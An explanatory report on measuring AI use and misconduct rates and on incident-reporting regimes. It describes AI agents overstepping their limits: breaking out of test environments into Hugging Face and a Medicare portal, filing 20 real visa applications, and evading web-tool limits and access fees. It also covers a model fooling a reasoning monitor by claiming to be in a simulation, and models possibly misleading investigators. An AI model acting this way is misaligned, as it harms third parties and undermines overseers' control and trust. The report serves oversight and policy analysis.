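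Business surveys cover users of every AI supplier. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, for example, the US Census Bureau asks firms with employees whether they use AI. A firm counts once whether it makes ten calls to a model or ten million, and the person answering may not know how colleagues use AI through their personal accounts.

None of these sources covers AI agents well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied 177,000 agent tools, which are software that lets an agent act on other systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that, in early 2026, half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many supported finance and business operations. These findings are evidence of what agents can do, but downloads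 are a weak measure of exposure because one download can lead to thousands of runs or none.

| Source | Unit | What it counts | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio (2024) | Conversation | Topics on Claude.ai's consumer plans | Business and API customers, rare topics |
| Economic Index | Conversation or API transcript | Work tasks, and how much of each the user hands over | Users of other companies' models |
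| Chatterji and colleagues | Message | Purposes of consumer ChatGPT use | Business plans and the API |
| WildChat, LMSYS | Conversation | Full text of shared chats | People unwilling to share, most ordinary users |
| Business surveys | Firm | Whether a firm uses AI | Volume of use, use the employer doesn't know about |
| AI Security Institute study | Agent tool | What tools can do, and downloads | Unpublished tools, number of runs |

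### Classifiers and action logs

The usual way to measure behaviour is to run a classifier on every conversation and flag those that seem to break a rule. Anthropic used Clio to check its own classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They compared the average score in each of Clio's clusters with the share of conversations in that cluster that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71.

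Where the classifiers disagreed with the Claude model's score, they had often made predictable mistakes. They flagged requests for help with a CV, possibly because CVs are full of personal details, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed sexual content when the user had asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, but only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats the Claude model's score as correct, so it can't reveal anything that both the model and the classifiers miss.

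Agents leave a log of actions, such as commands run, files changed and websites contacted. Monitoring software can search this log much as a classifier searches chats. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitors found the model circumventing a restriction in less than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in less than 0.0002%. These rates look tiny partly because they are measured per completion. If a completion is one response and an agent produces 200 of them during a task, 0.01% of completions could mean 2% of tasks.

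Comparing two models from their logs is difficult because people give them different work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a partial solution. The company takes a fixed set of real conversations, removes identifying details and has each model continue from the same point. For agent tasks, another model simulates the tools, using a snapshot of the files and the recorded tool responses. This gives every model the same work, but a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses and behave differently.

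That concern applies to any test used as a substitute for behaviour records, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, improving them if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for ranking models, but treating their failure rates as harm rates would have overestimated the danger.

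### Anthropic's search of past transcripts

A company can also search old transcripts for behaviour nobody was looking for at the time. Anthropic began doing this in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic widened the search several times.

| Reported | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
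|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems |
| September 2026 | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident |
| September 2026 | About 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity | The same four, and nothing else as severe |
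| October 2026 | A much wider range of cases in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allowed it | Less severe behaviour, in four categories |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports the October findings. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to a passage from the post quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as the summer's, found none, and then looked for less severe ones.

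Lowering the threshold for a finding produces more findings even if the model's behaviour stays the same, so the October cases aren't evidence that Claude was getting worse. Calculating a rate would also require the number of transcripts searched and the number of matching actions. The September figure of 481 million can't be used as the denominator because the October search covered different material.

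Even for the severe incidents, the rate depends almost entirely on what is counted in the denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 21 per million. Four in 481 million transcripts is about 0.008 per million, more than 2,500 times lower, even though the second search found every incident the first did. Most of the extra transcripts came from settings where such an incident was much less likely. The number of incidents is also debatable, because the four incidents took place over seven separate runs.

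The September search first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan selected. Anthropic reports that this process found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

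The July search missed the fourth incident because it did not cover the relevant transcripts. A better classifier cannot fix that kind of gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger one. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not screen traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Anyone dividing flags by total traffic for that period would have counted those exchanges as clean.

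Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. A monitor that checked only actions might not have been misled this way, which is a reason to keep action logs separate from the model's explanations.

All of these cases come from evaluations and internal use, and the cybersecurity evaluations ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. They are evidence of what the models may do, but not of how often deployed models do it. The companies' responses will also affect later counts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The log then contains a blocked attempt instead of a completed action,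 and analysts have to count the two consistently. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the company has also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. This lowers exposure, so fewer incidents next year would not show that the models behave better.

### How classifier errors change a rate

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, and 0.15% of conversations contain the behaviour it is meant to detect, the same percentage that OpenAI gave for users with signs of suicidal planning. The table shows the results for a million conversations if the classifier's specificity is 99.9% one year and 99.8% the next.

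| Per million conversations | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Real cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999 | 1,997 |
| All flags | 2,349 | 3,347 |
| Share of conversations flagged | 0.235% | 0.335% |
| Share of flags that are real | 57% | 40% |

Flags rise by 43% even though users and the model behave exactly as before. There are so many harmless conversations that wrongly flagging one more in every thousand adds almost a thousand false flags. The error rate can rise even if the company doesn't change its classifier. For example, if more people start playing Dungeons & Dragons with a chatbot, and the classifier tends to flag monsters, its overall specificity falls.

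Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for rare diseases, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. The share of conversations flagged consists of real cases caught plus false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

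For the first year, the formula gives (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00135 / 0.899, or 0.15%. The second year's flags also give 0.15% with the new specificity. With the old one, they give 0.26%, an apparent rise of 74%, which is a larger error than in the uncorrected flags. Wrongly assuming a specificity of 99.8% for the first year would give 0.04%, and assuming 99.7% would give a negative result. A negative result usually means the assumed specificity is too low, though it can also occur by chance when there are few flags.

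The correction stops being useful when the behaviour is very rare. With 5 real cases per million conversations and a specificity of 99.9%, there would be about 1,000 false flags and 4 or 5 real ones. The formula would subtract two almost equal numbers, so a tiny error in the specificity could change the estimate by more than the true rate. People then have to read every flagged conversation.

When flag rates are very low, missed cases are a bigger concern than false alarms. If monitors flag only 0.0002% of completions, false alarms can't exceed 0.0002% of completions. But if the monitors catch half of the real cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.0004%.

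### The human-checked sample

The only good way to estimate sensitivity and specificity is to have people read and label a sample of conversations. A simple random sample needs to be large. Reading 15,000 harmless conversations would estimate a specificity of 99.9% to within about 0.05 percentage points either way. In the example, the true share could then be anywhere between about 0.09% and 0.21%. Narrowing the specificity to within 0.02 points takes roughly 96,000 conversations. A random sample of 15,000 would also contain only about 22 real cases, too few to measure sensitivity well.

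It is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately:

true share = flagged share × share of flags confirmed + unflagged share × share of unflagged conversations that are real cases

In the first year of the example, this is 0.235% × 57.5% plus 99.765% × 0.015%, which again gives 0.15%. Reading 1,000 flagged conversations would determine the first part to within about 0.007 percentage points. The second part is harder to estimate because only one unflagged conversation in about 6,700 is a real case, so reviewers who read 10,000 would find one or two. If they found two, missed cases could plausibly make up anything from almost nothing to 0.07% of all conversations. When the classifier produces a score rather than just a yes or no, reviewers can read more of the conversations just below the cut-off, where most of the missed cases should be, and weight the results to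 correct for the uneven sampling.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label one in a thousand harmless conversations as a real case, 10,000 unflagged conversations will produce about ten false positives alongside the one or two real cases. A second reviewer should therefore check every positive without knowing what the first decided.

The validation sample must come from the same traffic and period as the flags. Anthropic's classifiers caught 60% of one kind of problematic conversation and 31% of another, so a change in what users ask for changes the average sensitivity even if the classifier stays the same. An old sample, or one from public chats, may not reflect that change.

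Outside analysts usually can't read users' conversations, but they can ask the company for four numbers for each period that don't reveal what any user wrote: the number of conversations screened, the number flagged, the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, and the number of missed cases reviewers found among unflagged conversations. Analysts need the other three numbers to interpret the number of flags.

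### Why two companies' figures rarely match

Chatterji and colleagues found that coding makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Tamkin and colleagues found that it makes up 15–25% of conversations in Claude.ai and the two public datasets. Claude may be more popular with programmers, but the gap could also come from the studies' different units, periods and definitions of coding.

Coding's share of use can differ greatly depending on whether conversations or messages are counted. If 10 of 100 conversations are about coding and have 20 messages each, while the other 90 have 5 each, coding makes up 10% of conversations but 31% of messages (200 of 650). This difference in units could make the measured gap between Claude and ChatGPT smaller than the real one. Checking this would require the average length of a coding conversation at each company.

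Definitions matter more when measuring behaviour. One company may count any conversation in which the user mentions self-harm, while another counts only those in which the user states a plan. Companies with different policies also flag identical text differently. Both usage studies drew their data from consumer plans, so they provide little information about banks or hospitals that use the model through an API. Trends within one company are more reliable than comparisons between companies, as long as the company hasn't changed its unit, sample or classifier. To get comparable numbers, companies could each run the same classifier on their own data and check it against samples labelled under the same instructions.

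### What companies disclose

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has examined how much of this information reaches the public. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya looked for four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They concluded that developers collect some of this information but generally do not share it, even in aggregate.

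Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that companies that control access to their models share usage data, and little tracking of how open models are used. Anthropic's work with Clio was an early exception. Most of the public information on usage came from outsiders' surveys, investigations and datasets. The companies that control access do monitor model behaviour for policy violations, but there was little evidence that anyone publishes summaries of the findings. Pratt and Tanjaya's traffic figures date from January 2025, before OpenAI's usage study and Anthropic's transcript searches, so the public record has improved since, mostly through one-off publications whose scope and timing the companies choose.

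Pratt and Tanjaya group the obstacles under five headings: missing standards, barriers to sharing data, conflicting incentives, a lack of shared infrastructure, and the scattered use of open models. The lack of standards makes it easy for each company to say that reporting is somebody else's job. They suggest that the companies that build applications may be best placed to collect usage information, and model developers to combine and publish it. The maker of the homework app, for example, would count conversations by age group and subject and send the totals to Anthropic, which can't get them from Amazon.

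## How reporting rules and incentives decide which incidents are recorded

Most of the disclosures described so far were voluntary. The company decided what to look for, what to publish and when. The EU and California have laws that require developers to report some incidents, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Even under such a law, an event has to pass through several steps before an analyst can count it. For reports that come from the organisation responsible, the reporting probability splits into four parts:

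reporting probability = detected × covered × filed × visible

An analyst sees an event through an organisation's report only if somebody notices the event, a law or voluntary scheme covers it, the organisation files the report, and the analyst has access to it. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the analyst sees one event in sixteen. Victims and journalists can start a record without the organisation's help, but they often don't know that an AI system was involved.

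### What each regime requires

| Regime | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (delayed to December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers must alert them | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities |
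| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Incidents involving critical harm | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office |
| US federal guidance (October 2026) | Nobody has to | Control incidents and near-misses | None | NIST, the NSA and affected parties |

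The table has no column for exposure because none of these regimes requires companies to report their total number of conversations or agent runs. Even with perfect compliance, the reports would give a regulator a count of incidents but not a rate. For self-driving cars, by contrast, analysts can calculate a crash rate by dividing crashes by miles driven.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviews reporting systems in medicine, transport and computer security. It lists what the designers of such a system have to specify: which events to report, what information to give about each, who reports, when, who receives the reports, and which penalties or protections apply. The missing number of agent runs in the same month would be easy to add to the information required about each event.

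The EU's AI Act uses one definition for both of its tracks. As Hennis explains in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026), a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
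- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models and is already in force. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and other developers signed in 2025, adds the reporting deadlines. Article 73 applies to high-risk uses such as hiring. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Omnibus, postponed the duties for those uses to 2 December 2027, so until then the provider of a biased hiring system does not have to report it under Article 73.

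California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident for frontier models, meaning those trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state exempts reports of these incidents from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymised summary each year.

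*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as intended to generate more evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Most of that evidence will go to officials. An outside analyst may learn how many reports California received but not which model each one concerned.

On 18 November 2026, an expert panel convened by California's governor proposed cutting the 15-day limit to 48 hours and widening the range of reportable incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December, so the limit was still 15 days at the start of that month.

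The US federal government offers guidance on reporting AI incidents but imposes no general duty to report them. In October 2026, the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three cover reporting. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them, developers should tell the parties whose systems an agent compromised, meet their legal duties, and then share further details with NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it damaged. Such details would be much more useful to an analyst comparing models than a standard breach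 notice.

The White House has gone further, at least in its announcements. In October, its Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the Trump administration's term for AI, announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process, as Hoefer reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

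### How a definition decides whether an event counts

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed real US visa applications. According to Hoefer, the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

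Nobody was hurt and nothing broke, so this almost certainly isn't a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in California. It probably does count as a control incident under the federal guidance, which defines one as a significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches a rule or safeguard meant to keep it within its task or under human oversight. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.

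The visa applications are harder to classify under the older US definition of a cybersecurity incident. Its first half covers threats to data and systems, and there were none here. Its second half also covers violations of acceptable use policies, which could include submitting test applications to a live government website.

The same exercise works for other events.

| Event | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | Federal control incident |
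|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI notified the EU | No, according to state officials | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents use a disused German wiki as a message board | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| A person dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages it | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not |

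The EU and California entries for Hugging Face come from Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). Hennis reached the EU verdict on the wiki by checking each of the four outcomes, and he calls it an inference from the text. The remaining entries are also inferred from the wording, and a regulator could disagree.

The EU's definition requires a bad outcome, whether or not the system misbehaved, while the federal definition requires only misbehaviour. A suicide could therefore appear only in the EU collection, and a stray visa application only in the federal one. Adding the two collections together would give a total that measures neither harm nor loss of control.

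An event's category also depends on its cause. Under the federal guidance, an action is not "uninstructed" if an outsider told the agent to do it, for example through text planted on a web page (a prompt injection). If someone had planted an instruction to use the live visa form, the same 20 applications would not primarily count as a control incident. This distinction is reasonable for engineers who want to know whether the model itself caused the problem, but it means that an event may be counted in a different category after an investigation. It is safer to record the event first and its cause in a separate field.

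The visa applications could also count as one incident, two (May and August) or twenty, because the guidance describes an incident as an occurrence involving one or more agents. Severity scores would help, because twenty trivial events would no longer outweigh one serious one, but the guidance leaves developing them to future work.

### What counts as a near-miss

The federal guidance defines a control near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent's attempt to leave its test environment is a near-miss if a firewall stops it, and an incident if the agent gets out, even if it does no damage.

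A system that counts harms would class a harmless escape as a near-miss, so "near-miss" refers to different events in different collections. The visa applications are a full control incident, but at most a near-miss in a collection that counts harms. An analyst combining two sources should check which outcome each source's near-misses came close to.

Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. This includes near-misses, but "could have" is broad. A company with many monitors will find more near-misses than one with few, and two companies may disagree about what was reasonably foreseeable.

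Better safeguards also turn some control incidents into near-misses. Suppose agents attempt 100 escapes a year, both before and after a new filter raises the share blocked from 50% to 90%. Control incidents fall from 50 to 10, and near-misses rise from 50 to 90. Someone who saw only the near-misses would think the danger had almost doubled, so reports should give both counts together. Near-misses are worth collecting despite these problems because they are more common than incidents and so provide more data for estimating risk.

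### Whom the thresholds leave out

Thresholds based on computing power exclude smaller developers. Matias and Zhang, in a memo on New York's law, argue that such thresholds also fail for agents. An agent built on a modest model can do damage if it runs unsupervised with access to a bank account, while a far larger model that only answers questions may pose less risk. They suggest criteria based on the agent's autonomy, the setting it works in, and the tools it can use. These criteria would match the risk better, but a regulator can more easily check how much computing power went into a model than how much autonomy its users give it.

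Deployers are mostly outside the rules as well. The homework app's maker trains no frontier model, so SB 53 doesn't require it to report anything. The EU will require deployers to report incidents, but only for high-risk systems and only from December 2027. An employer that finds a serious incident in its hiring software will then have to tell the provider first, followed by the importer or distributor and the authority. Hennis thinks this order makes sense because the provider is the one able to investigate the system. A provider could also receive reports of the same fault from dozens of employers, which would help an analyst only if each report names the system and its version.

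Contracts could fill part of the gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop where participants called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. Such a term could require Anthropic or AWS to tell the homework app's maker about a fault, but it would not create a public record.

For open models, there may be nobody in a position to report an incident. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang find this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. The developer of an open model would not see such a worm, and the person running it has no intention of reporting it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole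 supply chain, from developer to deployer. The first reports of a worm would probably come from its victims, who are unlikely to know which model it used.

Diffuse harms, such as a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot, fall outside the definition of a reportable incident. The federal guidance covers an agent's actions rather than a user's decline. The EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" can cover more of these harms, but the duty to report under Article 73 begins when the provider establishes a causal link, with a limit of 15 days from learning of the incident. A provider is unlikely to establish such a link for a harm that built up over two years and also had other causes.

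Some of these gaps may narrow. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The guide would not require reporting, but it could give deployers shared terms for events that current rules do not cover.

### From event to publication

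Deadlines in reporting laws generally run from the moment a company learns of an incident. Two cases from 2026 show how long that can take. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In the other, OpenAI's agents gained access to Services Australia's portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Some of the dates come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of a security company.

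| Stage | False police tip | Medicare portal access |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | June |
| Company detects it | Late September, after 72 days | August |
| Company tells those affected | Early October | September, 84 days after the event |
| Public learns of it | By 9 October | By October |

The Philadelphia police criticised the delay, nearly all of which was the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip. A reporting deadline that starts at detection could not have shortened that period. Anthropic told the police within about a week and a half of finding the tip, so a 15-day limit would have changed nothing, and a 48-hour limit would have saved little more than a week.

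The Medicare dates are less informative because two of the stages are known only by month. Detection could have taken anywhere from 32 to 83 of the 84 days. OpenAI's monitoring was slow if detection took 83 days, but if it took 32, the company then waited more than seven weeks to tell Australia. A useful incident record therefore needs an exact date for each stage, and a separate date for notifying the authorities if that happened on another day.

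These dates also determine when an event seems to have happened. A count taken on 31 August 2026 would have missed both cases, although both events had already happened. If a news-based database files entries under the date of the article, this is harder to notice because a summer event looks like an autumn one.

Evidence can also be lost during a long delay, since AWS keeps prompts for at most 30 days. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data frontier developers must preserve, and it also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible for an incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a case that showed the need for such identification. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents were responsible.

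Even a full log may not be enough if investigators depend on the model to explain it. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results, can encourage models to mislead testers and investigators, and that no method reliably prevents this. The federal guidance recommends that people verify the key facts and use models from a different family as a cross-check.

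### Why organisations keep quiet

A good incident report also provides evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that a candid account sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Plaintiffs and prosecutors want the same information. The legal risk is real. In the week of 18 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

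Companies can limit this risk by running an investigation through their lawyers, because legal privilege may then keep the findings out of court. National Law Review advises planning for this where appropriate, and notes that the federal guidance doesn't mention privilege. The advice is sensible for a company, but it means that the best account of why an incident happened may never become public.

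Fear of regulators also discourages companies from reporting. In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), the business professor Timothy Laseter says the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they expect a report to lead to punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. The Californian proposals include a stricter duty to report and a power to shut down dangerous systems. But the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so a company that reports and cooperates should have less to fear from it than one that waits.

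Concern for its reputation gives a company the most reason to stay silent about an incident when nobody else knows of it, not even the victim, and in those cases an analyst has no second source. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face breach, since the victim had announced it. But Hennis, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. The company confirmed the story in September, after Reuters had reported it, and acknowledged that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

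Reporting also takes work. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous criteria can discourage people from reporting or overwhelm an agency with poor-quality reports. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they propose shared infrastructure to make reporting easier. A common report format, which the NIST workshop's participants also wanted, would help analysts as much as companies.

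Unreported incidents are hard to count. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates from lab reports and other documented cases that the true number is probably over 80. These figures suggest that the companies disclosed fewer than 40% of incidents. But the 80 is one person's tally of cases that left some trace, so it omits events that nobody detected, and both numbers depend on what is counted as a single incident.

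### Confidential channels, as in aviation

Aviation has long had a way for people to report safety problems with less fear of punishment. Pilots, controllers and others can report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. According to Gailmard and colleagues, reporters are shielded from civil liability and immune from FAA enforcement, including the suspension of a flying certificate. The public sees only anonymised reports.

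Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited aviation when he proposed a small international pilot of AI incident reporting on 28 October. He wants countries to agree first on common categories and then on how to exchange the information securely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He noted that businesses and governments using AI also encounter failures and near-misses that nobody is currently required to report. GovAI's brief also suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements to protect companies that report early and candidly.

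Aviation's protections for people who report mistakes are an imperfect model for AI companies. A pilot who reports a mistake is protecting a personal licence, while an AI company would be protecting itself from lawsuits over damage to others. Giving the company immunity could leave the people harmed worse off. Protecting the individual engineer who reports would be easier to justify, as would barring the use of the report itself in court while allowing victims to sue on other evidence.

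Confidentiality also shifts information from the public to the agency. In an invented comparison, two schemes are each applied to the same 1,000 unauthorised actions by AI agents, and the companies detect half of them under both schemes.

| | Narrow public duty | Broad confidential channel |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 500 | 500 |
| Covered by the scheme | 50 (10%) | 400 (80%) |
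| Filed | 45 (90%) | 160 (40%) |
| Published with the developer's name | 45 | 0 |

The agency that runs the confidential channel learns of more than three times as many events, but an outside analyst cannot link any of them to a developer. Which scheme is better depends on whether the agency acts on what it learns. Reports from a voluntary channel also can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because the 40% who file are not a random sample and that percentage may change from year to year.

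However, a reporting system can offer protection and still publish its data. Among the eleven systems in Gailmard and colleagues' table, the US database of adverse reactions to vaccines combines a liability shield for manufacturers and health workers with public access to the data. An AI equivalent could publish the model's name, the date and the type of failure, but withhold the name of the person who reported it.

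Companies also exchange safety information among themselves, and this is even less visible. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against confusing such exchanges with incident reporting. Slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as formal notice to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange for collective learning. Every large developer can therefore learn about a problem through these exchanges without it appearing in any incident record.

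### Protection for insiders

Employees can report incidents that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers, and the Californian panel wants to extend protection to contractors and former employees. Such protection makes it more likely that somebody files a report once the company has detected an event. It doesn't help while nobody at the company knows about the event, as was the case with the police tip for 72 days.

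Insiders' reports are a poor basis for estimating how often incidents happen, because they depend on a few people's willingness to risk their careers, they tend to concern the most alarming events, and one resignation can produce several at once. They are mainly useful as a check on the company's own reports. If an insider reveals an incident that the company left out, its reports are incomplete, and the analyst has a reason to lower the assumed probability that an incident gets reported. Wei and Heim exclude whistleblowing from their framework, which covers only safety and rights incidents that AI causes.

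### Legal duties and how wide to make them

Gailmard and colleagues note from experience in other sectors that voluntary reporting schemes miss events even when they protect the people who report. They recommend that the law require core AI developers to report incidents, starting with narrowly defined, severe events. A voluntary channel would take reports of lesser harms, as well as reports from users and companies further down the supply chain. The US Food and Drug Administration takes this approach to medical devices. It requires reports from manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals, and accepts voluntary reports from patients and individual doctors.

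One argument for starting with narrow reporting criteria is that vague criteria produce noise, and an agency can widen narrow ones later. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers. But each amendment changes which incidents are recorded, so analysts can't directly compare counts from before and after it.

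In its brief, GovAI recommends wider reporting duties from the outset, with mandatory reporting of near-misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events. It bases this argument on the summer of 2026, when several jurisdictions already had reporting laws but the public learned about the incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies they had breached and government evaluators.

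The two proposals are closer than they look, because Gailmard and colleagues would include security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior" among the severe events. Their narrow duty would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, which California's did not. California's threshold is narrow in a different way, since most of it depends on death, injury or catastrophe. The two proposals would still differ on the visa applications, which GovAI's duty would cover as an incident during testing and Gailmard and colleagues' would probably leave to voluntary reporting.

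Mandatory reporting of near-misses has a precedent in the same table of eleven systems. Pilots and air traffic controllers must report near mid-air collisions, and the FAA uses reports without names and publishes only aggregate summaries. Distance shows whether two aircraft came too close, but AI has no agreed equivalent. A mandatory scheme for AI could start with something as easy to check, such as any unauthorised connection from a test environment to an outside system.

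A duty to report doesn't guarantee a good report. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Independent investigators also have their own incentives. At a hearing in California, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they want to keep working with. The Californian panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

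Wei and Heim's framework is a way to compare designs for a reporting system and consider when each is appropriate, and they don't recommend a single one. One choice is whether a regulator or an agency without enforcement powers should run the system. NASA's part in aviation reporting suggests that people may be more candid with a body that can't punish them, but a regulator can compel a company to answer follow-up questions.

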